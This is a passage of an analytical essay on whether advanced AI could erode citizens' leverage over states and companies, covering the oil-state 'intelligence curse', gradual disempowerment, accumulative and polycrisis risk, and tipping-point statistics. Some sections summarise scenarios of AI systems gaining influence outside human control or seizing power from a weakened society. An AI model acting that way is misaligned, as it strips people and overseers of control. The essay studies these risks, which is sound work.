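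Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for a country to become more authoritarian as its resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined that evidence in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980 onwards. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and collected the money themselves. If this change explains the later effect, the effect depends on whether the revenue reaches the government, and the same would hold for AI.

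Later work also suggests that a country's existing institutions matter. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Norway's experience is encouraging for the United States and other democracies with large AI industries, but oil supplies only about 30% of its state revenue, so its government has always needed taxpayers.

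Drago and Laine also use a comparison by Eibl and Hertog of two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources:

| Deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oman (child mortality) | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea (infant mortality) | 263 | 109 |

The rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea had oil money and did not need their people's taxes. Oman's ruler built public services quickly, while Equatorial Guinea's built hardly any outside the security forces. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. Whether a ruler who does not need taxes still provides for his people therefore seems to depend on whether they can threaten him. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that threat too. If they are right, the danger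 is greater than the experience of oil states suggests.

The Gulf states also show that being needed doesn't guarantee rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, but they have few rights because the government can deport any of them and hire someone else. The economy needs citizens far less, yet they receive generous benefits. Workers gain bargaining power when they can act together, so AI could weaken them well before it replaced all of them, by making each one easier to do without.

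### Larger organisations with fewer people in charge

Earlier machines mostly replaced physical labor. Electric circuits carried information to people who had to think about it, so the number of office jobs grew enormously. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the resulting literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. He fears that AI will reverse this.

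Myerson's argument starts from the pandemic, when some people, whom he calls networkers, could work from home, while caretakers had to go out because they looked after something or somebody in a particular place. A networker receives digital information, applies experience to it and sends out more digital information. In principle, AI can learn any job of that kind from enough examples. Networkers include many of the people who run companies and government departments. If AI makes administration cheap, Myerson expects fewer people to direct larger organisations and much of the middle class to be pushed back into caretaking.

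Replacing administrators with AI affects citizens' rights because administrators are a check on the people above them. A minister who wants 5,000 officials to do something illegal has to worry that some of them will refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If 50 officials and a set of AI agents did the same work, the minister would have fewer people to persuade.

Cheap administration could also help small organisations, since three people with good AI may be able to compete with a company of 300. Carvalho thinks this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that was cheap to train and run. If anyone can run such models, AI companies can't threaten to cut off a country or a firm. But Carvalho points out that most of the internet's profits went to platforms such as Google and Amazon rather than to the makers of network equipment. A platform built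 on cheap AI could grow even faster, because it wouldn't have to hire many people.

Myerson suggests taxing AI to pay for education, since people may otherwise invest less in their own skills. He also wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. In earlier work he argued that a mayor who governs well can build a reputation and challenge national leaders, which gives voters more alternatives. Local government also suits his division of jobs, because caretakers work in a particular place and councils depend on them directly. But a council needs its own revenue to act independently. If most taxes came from a few AI companies and reached councils through the national treasury, a mayor who opposed the national government could lose funding.

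### Who would still pay for schools

Drago and Laine apply the lesson of the oil states to AI. They argue that once AI produces most of the wealth, governments and companies will lose their reason to invest in people, a problem they call the intelligence curse. In their view, parents might well always prefer human teachers, but this wouldn't save the schools, because someone would still have to fund them.

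Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 per child and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $50,000 in today's money. At a 30% tax rate, the state gets $15,000 back, a profit of $5,000. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $20,000, the state gets $6,000 back and loses $4,000. A government that cared only about revenue would close the school. But parents may value the year at far more than $10,000 for other reasons, and in a democracy they can vote to keep it.

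Pensioners are good evidence for the power of votes. Most no longer work, few could fight, and many pay little tax, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. Carvalho himself asks readers to consider the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American state pension. But pensioners have advantages that a permanently jobless population would lack. They earned their pensions by working, and most workers expect to grow old and so want the system to continue.

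Another answer to the intelligence curse is to spread ownership of the capital, so that people receive AI's profits directly. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The payment is popular, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, though owners would still rely on courts and officials to enforce their claims. Voters can demand such ownership much more easily while the economy still depends on their work.

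Competition between countries could undermine both solutions. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind its rivals. Yet France and Denmark collect over 40% of national income in tax, even though countries already compete for investment. Whether that could continue depends on how easily AI companies could move, and large data centres are hard to move once built.

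One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The reader also found the scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI stops improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous, with a handful of equally matched owners in control. This second objection is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't make people any safer, since an AI that kept improving could threaten the owners as well.

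### Rich households that live apart

Carvalho describes an even more extreme outcome, which he presents as an unlikely worst case. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and uses the profit to pay for food, clothes, a cook and a gardener. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food, sew its clothes and keep its house. It would then need neither customers nor employees. The state would lose corporate tax, income tax, payroll tax and sales tax, because nobody would have bought or sold anything.

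Social ties would disappear along with the money. Even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and a butcher, and owed protection to the peasants who worked his land. Carvalho argues that a household with robots would have no such ties, so its members would have less and less in common with other people and less sympathy for them. Everyone else might have fewer working adults to learn from, invest less in their own skills and spend more time in virtual worlds. His nearest historical comparison is the damage that colonisers did to indigenous societies, many of which lost ways of working and living that had lasted thousands of years.

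The idea of a self-sufficient household is the weakest part of the argument. Robots need chips, metals and electricity that hardly any family could produce alone, so rich households would go on trading with one another. They would also want protection from each other, and therefore courts, police and some kind of government. These needs would keep a state in existence, but they wouldn't give the robots' owners a reason to share it with everyone else.

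Rivalry among the rich could help citizens, because a group that is losing a struggle for power can look for allies among ordinary voters. Carvalho accepts that citizens may have to rely on this, but he puts most of his hope in competition policy. He proposes that regulators consider how much of the economy one person controls, as well as each company's market share. Someone who owns 51% of a company can have it buy 51% of other companies, which can then buy 51% of others. The owner then controls all three levels of companies but is entitled to only 51%, 26% and 13% of their respective profits. An investor could control a large part of the AI industry this way without appearing to own most of it.

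Citizens could vote to protect themselves if they saw the danger coming, but many may not expect it to affect them. In a July 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major effect on workers over 20 years, but only 28% expected one on their own job. Many people may have changed their minds since then, but if most still believe that AI will replace somebody else, they have little reason to demand a share of the capital now.

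### Between despotism and disorder

All these arguments depend on the state staying strong, but Bullock and colleagues consider whether AI could also make it too weak. They build on Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, which argues that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly balanced in power. A state much stronger than society is a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order or provide services is an "absent Leviathan". In a free country, the state and society grow stronger together, each pushing back against the other.

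*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) scores countries' histories on these two scales. Britain stays in the corridor throughout, while China leaves it towards despotism after 1949 and Iran after 1979. Congo ends with about 3.2 for both state and society, so its poverty looks more like the result of a weak state than of a rich one that can ignore its people, which makes it a poor model for the intelligence curse. The scores largely match the book's verdicts, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the language models may have learned those verdicts from the book or from discussions of it.

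AI could strengthen the state by making enforcement cheap. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty crossings, and the police mostly let them. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla's driving software recalled for doing the same. Bullock and colleagues fear that governments could use AI cameras to enforce every law this strictly against people as well. Many laws, like highway speed limits, are tolerable because officials don't enforce them fully, and citizens would notice the change only when they were fined.

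But people and companies can use AI to hide things too. It could help them set up complicated finances or false identities, and billions of AI agents could do more business than any regulator can follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that much central regulation will collapse and that private security, mutual aid and exclusive clubs will return, reversing changes made in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

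The two dangers might partly cancel out, since the corridor depends on the balance between state and society. Page describes ways AI can help citizens. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, those who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true statements from false ones, but they improved about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so this isn't yet evidence that AI shifts power towards citizens.

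Bullock and colleagues point out that democracies adapted to the mass movements of the industrial age with social insurance and collective bargaining. They propose similar adjustments to AI, such as better privacy technology and human oversight of automated decisions. Their example of tax audits shows that the same tool can work for or against ordinary citizens. American tax software has audited many poor families because their returns are simple enough for it to process. More capable AI could audit the complicated returns of the rich, if the government chose to use it for that.

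Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will replace officials as neatly as this implies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which solved some problems of organisation and created others. They also argue that statistical models do worse in rare situations than in common ones. AI's rapid progress on unfamiliar problems has weakened the second point, but the first still holds, because someone has to decide what automated officials should do and check that they do it. However, this might take very few people, so a state that keeps some human officials may still not need the wider public.

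### Workers' share of income and of taxes

American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous record low was 52.8%, set one quarter earlier, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites a broader Commerce Department measure, covering the whole economy, that puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of national income.

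Workers' share has fallen, but AI needn't be the cause. Carvalho cites research from 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, which already put the share at its lowest since the Great Depression. Businesses also still use as much labour as before. In the third quarter, hours worked stayed the same while output grew at an annual rate of 4.9%. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay, after inflation, by only 0.7%. Workers are getting a smaller part of what they help to produce, but that doesn't mean employers could manage without them.

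The sources of US federal revenue had changed much less by the 2024 fiscal year, when individual income and payroll taxes together supplied about 84% of the total, compared with about 86% in 2019. The 84% figure predates the most capable AI agents and overstates the share that comes from work, because income tax also covers investment gains. Drago and Laine suggest that a country is falling under the intelligence curse when its sources of revenue start to resemble those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so most rich countries' revenue sources would have to change a great deal to reach that point. Because the list includes Norway as well as Saudi Arabia and Congo, a country's revenue sources can't show how its government will treat its people.

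### Rights that outlast the need for them

Suppose a government would save $10 billion a year by abolishing free elections, because it could drop policies that only voters want. But people would then evade $20 billion in taxes, strikes would cost $10 billion, soldiers would demand another $6 billion to stay loyal, and uncooperative officials would waste $4 billion. Democracies abroad would also cut back trade worth $5 billion. The government keeps elections as long as these costs total more than $10 billion.

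| Needs that AI has removed | Cost of abolishing elections | Are there elections? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | $45 billion | yes |
| taxes | $25 billion | yes |
| taxes and work | $15 billion | yes |
| taxes, work and soldiers | $9 billion | no |

Elections continue as usual while the reasons for holding them disappear one by one, just as the shops go on accepting a town's banknotes. Anyone who checked only whether the country still voted would see no change until the last row.

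The result depends heavily on the costs unrelated to needing people. If they were $15 billion instead of $5 billion, elections would survive even after AI had removed all four needs. Constitutions, habit and politicians' own interests can all add to these costs. A party that loses an election can win the next one, whereas a politician who loses power in a dictatorship may go to prison. But a constitution also relies on people to carry it out. A court ruling against the government works only if officials and police obey it, so replacing them with AI could weaken the constitution too.

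A government may not need to abolish elections for citizens to lose their influence. Every British law still requires the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Citizens' votes could become a similar formality. Elections would still be regular and the counts honest, but the important spending decisions would be made in negotiations with the companies that paid most of the tax. The loss would show only when voters wanted something that those companies opposed. Even then it might look like an ordinary political defeat, because, as Carvalho notes, wealthy Americans already influence policy far more than other people do.

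The old bargain wouldn't necessarily return if the state came to depend on its citizens again, which is another example of hysteresis. If AI became too expensive and the government needed workers again, those workers would first have to rebuild the unions, parties and newspapers through which they used to make demands. As in Granovetter's crowd, few people would want to be the first to protest, particularly if the surveillance still worked.

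## Whether separate disruptions could add up to a permanent loss of human control

Citizens whose government no longer needs them could still try to protect themselves by boycotting companies, starting newspapers or winning over public opinion. Some researchers argue that these methods could all fail together, and that separate disruptions would then add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's chance of a good future. In one version of the argument, people lose influence everywhere without any crash, while in another, society grows fragile until a single event makes it collapse.

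### Six claims about losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue in six steps that people could lose control without any AI seizing it:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side explicitly, by acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
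3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and perhaps not even to keep themselves alive.

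The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit alignment" for what people do deliberately to make a system serve them, and "implicit alignment" for the ways it serves them without such effort. For example, nobody has to campaign for a supply of coffee, because farmers, drivers and baristas provide it to earn wages, and customers have wages to buy it with. People easily overlook implicit alignment because they have always had it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so companies mostly make things that people want. They would have less reason to do so if AI systems did most of the work and most of the buying.

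Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out, because until now ideas have needed people to carry them. AI systems could remove that limit by creating ideas and passing them to one another. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example also counts against the argument, because developers noticed the problem and now usually train their products not to do this.

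People could lose influence while getting richer. If their income doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall from 100% to 2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and think fast growth might hide it. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Parts of the argument are older. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at improving what it can measure, such as reported crime, while society loses control over what it cares about, such as safety. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies. Each company automates to work faster and prefers to trade with others that have done the same, until the companies supply one another and have no commercial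 reason to protect people. Critch later estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control and die out as a result, mostly through events in the 2030s. This estimate is his personal judgement, unsupported by any calculation.

### How one loss could lead to the next

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy system would rescue a failing one, in the way that governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. First, one system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Second, a rescue can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that used to depend on them. Third, the incentive to replace people exists in every system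 at once, so there may be no healthy system left to rescue the others.

In the tobacco example, smoking rates did eventually fall after scientists, courts and voters turned against the companies, though this took decades and came too late for millions of smokers. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that this correction depended on human scientists, judges and voters.

They give a similar answer to whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. Many might notice, but suppose voters want a law to protect jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising against the law, and each success leaves them with more to spend next time. People would be trying to protect their economic influence with other kinds of influence, such as voting, that were already shrinking.

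How far this goes depends on the strength of the links. Suppose automation costs ordinary people 5% of their influence over the economy. Companies use their gains to win favourable laws, and people lose a further 0.3 points for every point already lost. The losses are then 5, 1.5, 0.45 and so on, about 7% altogether. In general the total is

5/(1 − g),

where g is the further loss that follows from each point. If g is 0.9, people eventually lose 50%. If g is 1 or more, the losses never die away, and people end up with no influence at all. Kulveit and colleagues give many reasons to think that g is above zero. They don't show that it is anywhere near 1, and a permanent loss of control depends on that.

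### A perfect storm in 2040

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, with accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, many smaller AI harms weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, none of which matters much on its own.

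Her scenario is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, and criminals have linked them into networks that attack power grids. Governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Plans for a universal income have failed because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs, each with its own technology and currencies.

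Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unable to agree on what happened or whom to trust, so attempts to restore order fail. Faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications make matters worse. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

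The cyberattack is the trigger, but a healthier society might have recovered from it. In the same way, the town's banknotes could have survived a bigger rumour when they were still easy to check.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic only partly supports her argument, because it also showed how fast a connected world can recover. Global output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year. Vaccines and money also spread through global connections. Her scenario explains how a collapse could become global much better than why nobody could ever rebuild.

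She also responds to the complaint that nobody could track so many small harms. She considers this complexity realistic and wants researchers to simulate it. Until they do, the hypothesis is hard to test, because almost any harm could contribute to almost any collapse.

### Crises that use up the capacity to respond

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales gives a more specific account of how harms could combine in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). In a polycrisis, several crises interact and do more damage than they would separately. Bales divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make things much worse, and the result could be an existential catastrophe.

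He identifies four ways that one harm could reduce society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can create a large group of ambitious people who see no way up and try to overthrow those at the top, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people may fail to act because money protects them; the failure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing that there is a problem. Overloaded courts would fit easily on this list, since people who suffer some other harm from AI may need a judge to stop it.

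Bales also says more than Kasirzadeh about why the damage might last. A small group could use AI-run armies and surveillance to hold on to power indefinitely. The most powerful organisations could hand their decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that did. Or an AI could seize power from a society too weak and divided to resist, even if the same attempt would fail today. So someone who finds AI takeover far-fetched might still worry that it could happen after a decade of other crises.

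He claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, and he notes that some harms could help prevent others. For example, a few dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation. His approach is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

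### What each argument has to assume

| Assumption | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces people | in nearly every role that gives them influence | in enough jobs to cause lasting unrest |
| Competition punishes those who hold back | essential | helpful, but not essential |
| The effects reinforce one another | across economy, culture and state | across economy, politics and security |
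| No correction comes in time | people have lost the means to correct anything | institutions are too weak when the triggering event comes |
| The loss is permanent | people have nothing left to bargain with | the collapse is worldwide and nobody can rebuild |

Kasirzadeh's scenario requires much less automation than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, so slow progress in AI would be less reassuring about it. But it depends more on bad luck, because a society could stay fragile for decades without suffering an event large enough to break it.

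### Strikes, protests and countries that differ

Workers and voters do surprisingly little in either scenario. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out conflict, protest and people's changing ideas about what AI means. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. But she treats resistance to surveillance mainly as a cause of more surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolt.

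Jedlička has many historical examples to draw on. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI and won a contract that limits how studios can use it. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, and may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

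What people believe can matter as much as what is true. A healthy bank fails if enough customers think it is about to. Similarly, economists can't yet say how many entry-level jobs AI has removed, but voters who blame AI for layoffs may demand restrictions anyway. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that is set off by the mere expectation of superhuman AI and is strong enough to redirect the technology. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it. That warning is spreading, and in October CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience.

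Resistance can greatly reduce the losses in the earlier calculation. Suppose that for every point of influence people lose, protests and new laws win back 0.4 points. With g at 0.9, the total loss falls from 50% to 10%. With g at 1.1, where people would otherwise have lost everything, the loss stops at about 17%. But if surveillance reduces the amount won back to 0.05 points, losses with g at 1.1 again grow without limit. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people resist before governments have the means to stop them.

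Resistance can also fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Jedlička accepts that a defeated revolt may entrench the order it attacked, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt came.

His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, but the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its AI companies. If one country's people lost their influence, other countries could see it and choose differently. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries giving up AI's economic benefits would fall behind, so the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least say. Whether they are right depends on how much of those benefits a country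 would have to give up to preserve its people's influence.

### Time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, however fast the models improve. In a 2025 essay that treats AI as a normal technology, they distinguish three steps: inventing a method, building products with it, and reorganising work around those products. The last step has historically taken decades. For example, factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs, which took about 40 years. If AI follows that pattern, legislators and unions will have time to respond, and many people will move into supervising AI.

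Self-driving taxis fit this view quite well. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, recounts how Waymo spent over a decade on its cars before opening a fully driverless service to the public, starting in sunny suburbs with new roads laid out on a grid. By June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Although the change was slow, these cars no longer need a human driver.

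Skorburg thinks the unreliability of AI agents protects people from a sudden takeover for now. He worries more about how companies will make the agents reliable, which will mostly be by rebuilding human work around them. A slow change would give people longer to object, but the new buildings, contracts and habits that slow it down would also make it hard to reverse.

Adoption can also be fast. Most programmers took up AI tools within a few years, because a programmer can start using a chatbot without anyone reorganising the workplace. The German petrol stations that bought pricing software didn't need to reorganise much either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best to hospitals, courts and armies, where mistakes have serious consequences and many people have to agree to a change.

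In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could take over even a well-understood institution such as a government department. Much of a department's work is choosing between aims that nobody can measure on one scale. In the Second World War, American officials had to divide materials between the army and civilians. They could not calculate how many tyres a tank was worth, so they worked it out by arguing and adjusting at every level. Rulers who want AI to spare them these arguments may also learn less from it than they expect, because a dictatorship that punishes open dissent has few examples of it for training a program to predict the next revolt.

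This is a good reason to expect poor results from replacing officials with AI, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will try, because a minister may accept poor decisions in exchange for obedient staff. Farrell and Shalizi also give an example that supports the worry that people won't notice disruption in time. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades. The owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good wheat into a poor batch for it to earn the higher price, at the farmers' expense. Farmers felt cheated, but the system was so technical that they could hardly explain how, and they had trouble organising against it. Farrell and Shalizi expect people who lose out to AI to have the same difficulty.

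### Honest advisers and rich owners

Several AI safety researchers, Christiano among them, doubt that people would lose control if each had an AI that faithfully served them. People could ask their AIs where events were heading and, if the answer was bad, what to do. An AI might propose an agreement and help negotiate it with millions of other people's AIs. On this view, humanity could drift into disaster only if the AIs weren't faithful, which is the problem safety researchers are already working on.

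Christiano has also argued that people who neglect the future lose only part of their influence over it. Suppose AI systems outside human control hold 1% of the world's resources and devote all of it to gaining influence, while people hold 99% and devote a tenth of theirs. The AI systems would get about 9% of future influence, or 1 / (1 + 9.9). That is a serious loss, but people would keep the rest as long as they could copy any strategy that worked for the AI systems.

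The main difficulty is that people want things that conflict. Someone may want to be safe in 20 years and also want an assistant that never questions their beliefs or brings bad news. An AI could do everything its user asks and still let them drift into trouble. Advice alone wouldn't have saved Stack Overflow, because each programmer who left had a good reason to go. Easier negotiation might have, if it had let thousands of them agree to keep answering questions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests as quickly as the systems around them operate.

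Other critics accept most of the argument but expect power to end up with a few people, in which case it would be misleading to say that humanity had lost it. Companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who could sack the management and spend the profits as they liked. The paper describes a world in which people have no influence at all, but gives few of the steps by which today's owners would lose their dividends. One possible step is legal rights for AI systems, since an AI that could own property could keep its earnings. One of the paper's authors expects such rights to matter most.

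Owners may lose control too, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to factory owners. For everyone else, control by a few rich owners might feel much the same as an outcome in which the owners also lose control, but the two call for different remedies. Competition law and wider share ownership could help a lot in the first case but much less in the second.

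### Which assumptions the evidence reaches

People still do most of the work, even though American workers' share of income has fallen. The assumption that AI will replace nearly all human workers is therefore still a forecast about better AI. AI is improving so quickly that today's employment records are weak evidence about employment in 2030.

There is already some evidence that competition disadvantages those who limit their use of AI. On Freelancer.com, even applicants who wrote their own letters lost out after their competitors' use of AI made employers distrust tailored letters. The solution is a rule that binds all competitors, like the Hollywood contract. Studios that signed it don't lose work to one another by following it, though they could still lose viewers to films made elsewhere.

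Researchers know least about whether the effects reinforce one another across different parts of society. They have mostly studied feedback inside a single system, such as a website where the people who ask questions and the people who answer them leave together. To estimate g, they would need to know how much political influence people lose when AI reduces their share of income, and how much more income they lose as a result of having less influence. Multiplying the two gives g for that loop. The first number could be estimated, since political scientists have studied the influence of wealth for decades. But an estimate based on today's society could be much too low for a world where workers can no longer strike and soldiers can no longer refuse orders.

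People have corrected disruptions in time when one authority could act for everyone and the damage was easy to undo, as when an exchange stopped trading for five seconds. No single authority can act for the whole world economy or for culture. No society has yet lost control as AI disruptions added up, so there is no evidence either way on whether such a loss would be permanent.

### Looking for an equilibrium worth having

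A series of workshops that began in 2025 has focused on what stable arrangements might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Speakers at the first workshop disagreed about the effects of competition between states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued from history that competition sometimes forces governments to treat their own people badly. He and his co-authors had written earlier that under such pressure "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, arguing that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both keep looking after their citizens.

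They also had different hopes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone with other values could compete with "locusts", beings that use every resource to make more of themselves. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that future beings would differ enormously in power whatever anyone did, and that people should aim for a relationship like that between a good parent and a child. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call that disempowerment, since a child depends on the parent's goodwill. One of the organisers left thinking that nobody had described a convincing way to keep human interests safe. The best plan proposed was to ask AI for advice and hope that property rights held.

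The third workshop took place in Berkeley in May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists as an open question whether any equilibrium preserves human values that give no competitive advantage. The planned talks included one by Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future" and one by David Krueger, a co-author of Kulveit's, on how to pause AGI development.

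Patell's result assumes only two states, but it may matter more than that suggests, because most advanced AI models come from the United States and China. Two governments can watch each other closely, and each can make its restraint depend on the other's. If a dozen countries could build equally good AI, any one of them might get ahead by taking more from its citizens, and the others would find it harder to coordinate their restraint.

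## Whether statistics can warn of a social tipping point

Governments would have more time to agree on restraint if they knew that an arrangement was close to breaking while it still seemed to work. Counting the people who keep to it doesn't reveal this, because everyone may keep to it until it breaks, as all the town's shops took banknotes until the currency collapsed. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and nine colleagues suggested looking instead for early-warning signals, which are statistical changes in a system's fluctuations that may appear before a tipping point. Researchers can look for these signals without knowing exactly what holds the system together, so the idea is attractive for studying institutions such as science, where Sobkowicz hopes to use it.

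### Slower recovery from small shocks

Suppose a weekly survey measures how many people trust the local courts. Scandals push the figure down, popular verdicts push it up, and afterwards it drifts back to its usual level at a rate k per week. A week after a scandal, a share e^(−k) of the drop remains. That share is 37% if k is 1 and 90% if k is 0.1. At the slower rate, trust takes about seven weeks to regain half of what it lost.

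Near some tipping points, the rate of return k falls towards zero because the forces restoring the usual level become barely stronger than those driving people away from it. This is called critical slowing down. Researchers can detect it without following any single scandal. If random shocks of strength s keep arriving, the variance of the survey results (their average squared distance from the usual level) is s²/(2k), and the correlation between one week's result and the next is e^(−k), so both rise as k falls.

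| Recovery rate (k) | Variance | Correlation from week to week | Time to regain half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 | 0.7 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1 s² | 0.61 | 1.4 weeks |
| 0.1 | 5 s² | 0.90 | 6.9 weeks |

When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, but larger shocks also raise the variance. If a new tabloid made every scandal three times as damaging, the variance would rise ninefold, but the correlation would stay at 0.37. A rising correlation is therefore better evidence of an approaching tipping point than a rising variance.

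### Tipping points that come without a warning

In the model of the town's banknotes, a trader who refuses the notes by mistake is better off accepting them again and does so immediately, whether the cost of checking, c, is 0.3 or 0.9. Recovery stays this fast right up to the collapse, so the fluctuations give no warning of it.

This depends on how people adjust. Suppose traders in a second town returned more slowly when they gained less by returning. Near full acceptance, the recovery rate k would be about 1 − c, which is what a trader gains by accepting the notes when everyone else does. As c rose from 0.3 to 0.9, k would fall from 0.7 to 0.1, and the correlation between readings would rise from 0.50 to 0.90. That rise would give the second town a warning that the first doesn't get, even though both have the same incentives and the same tipping point.

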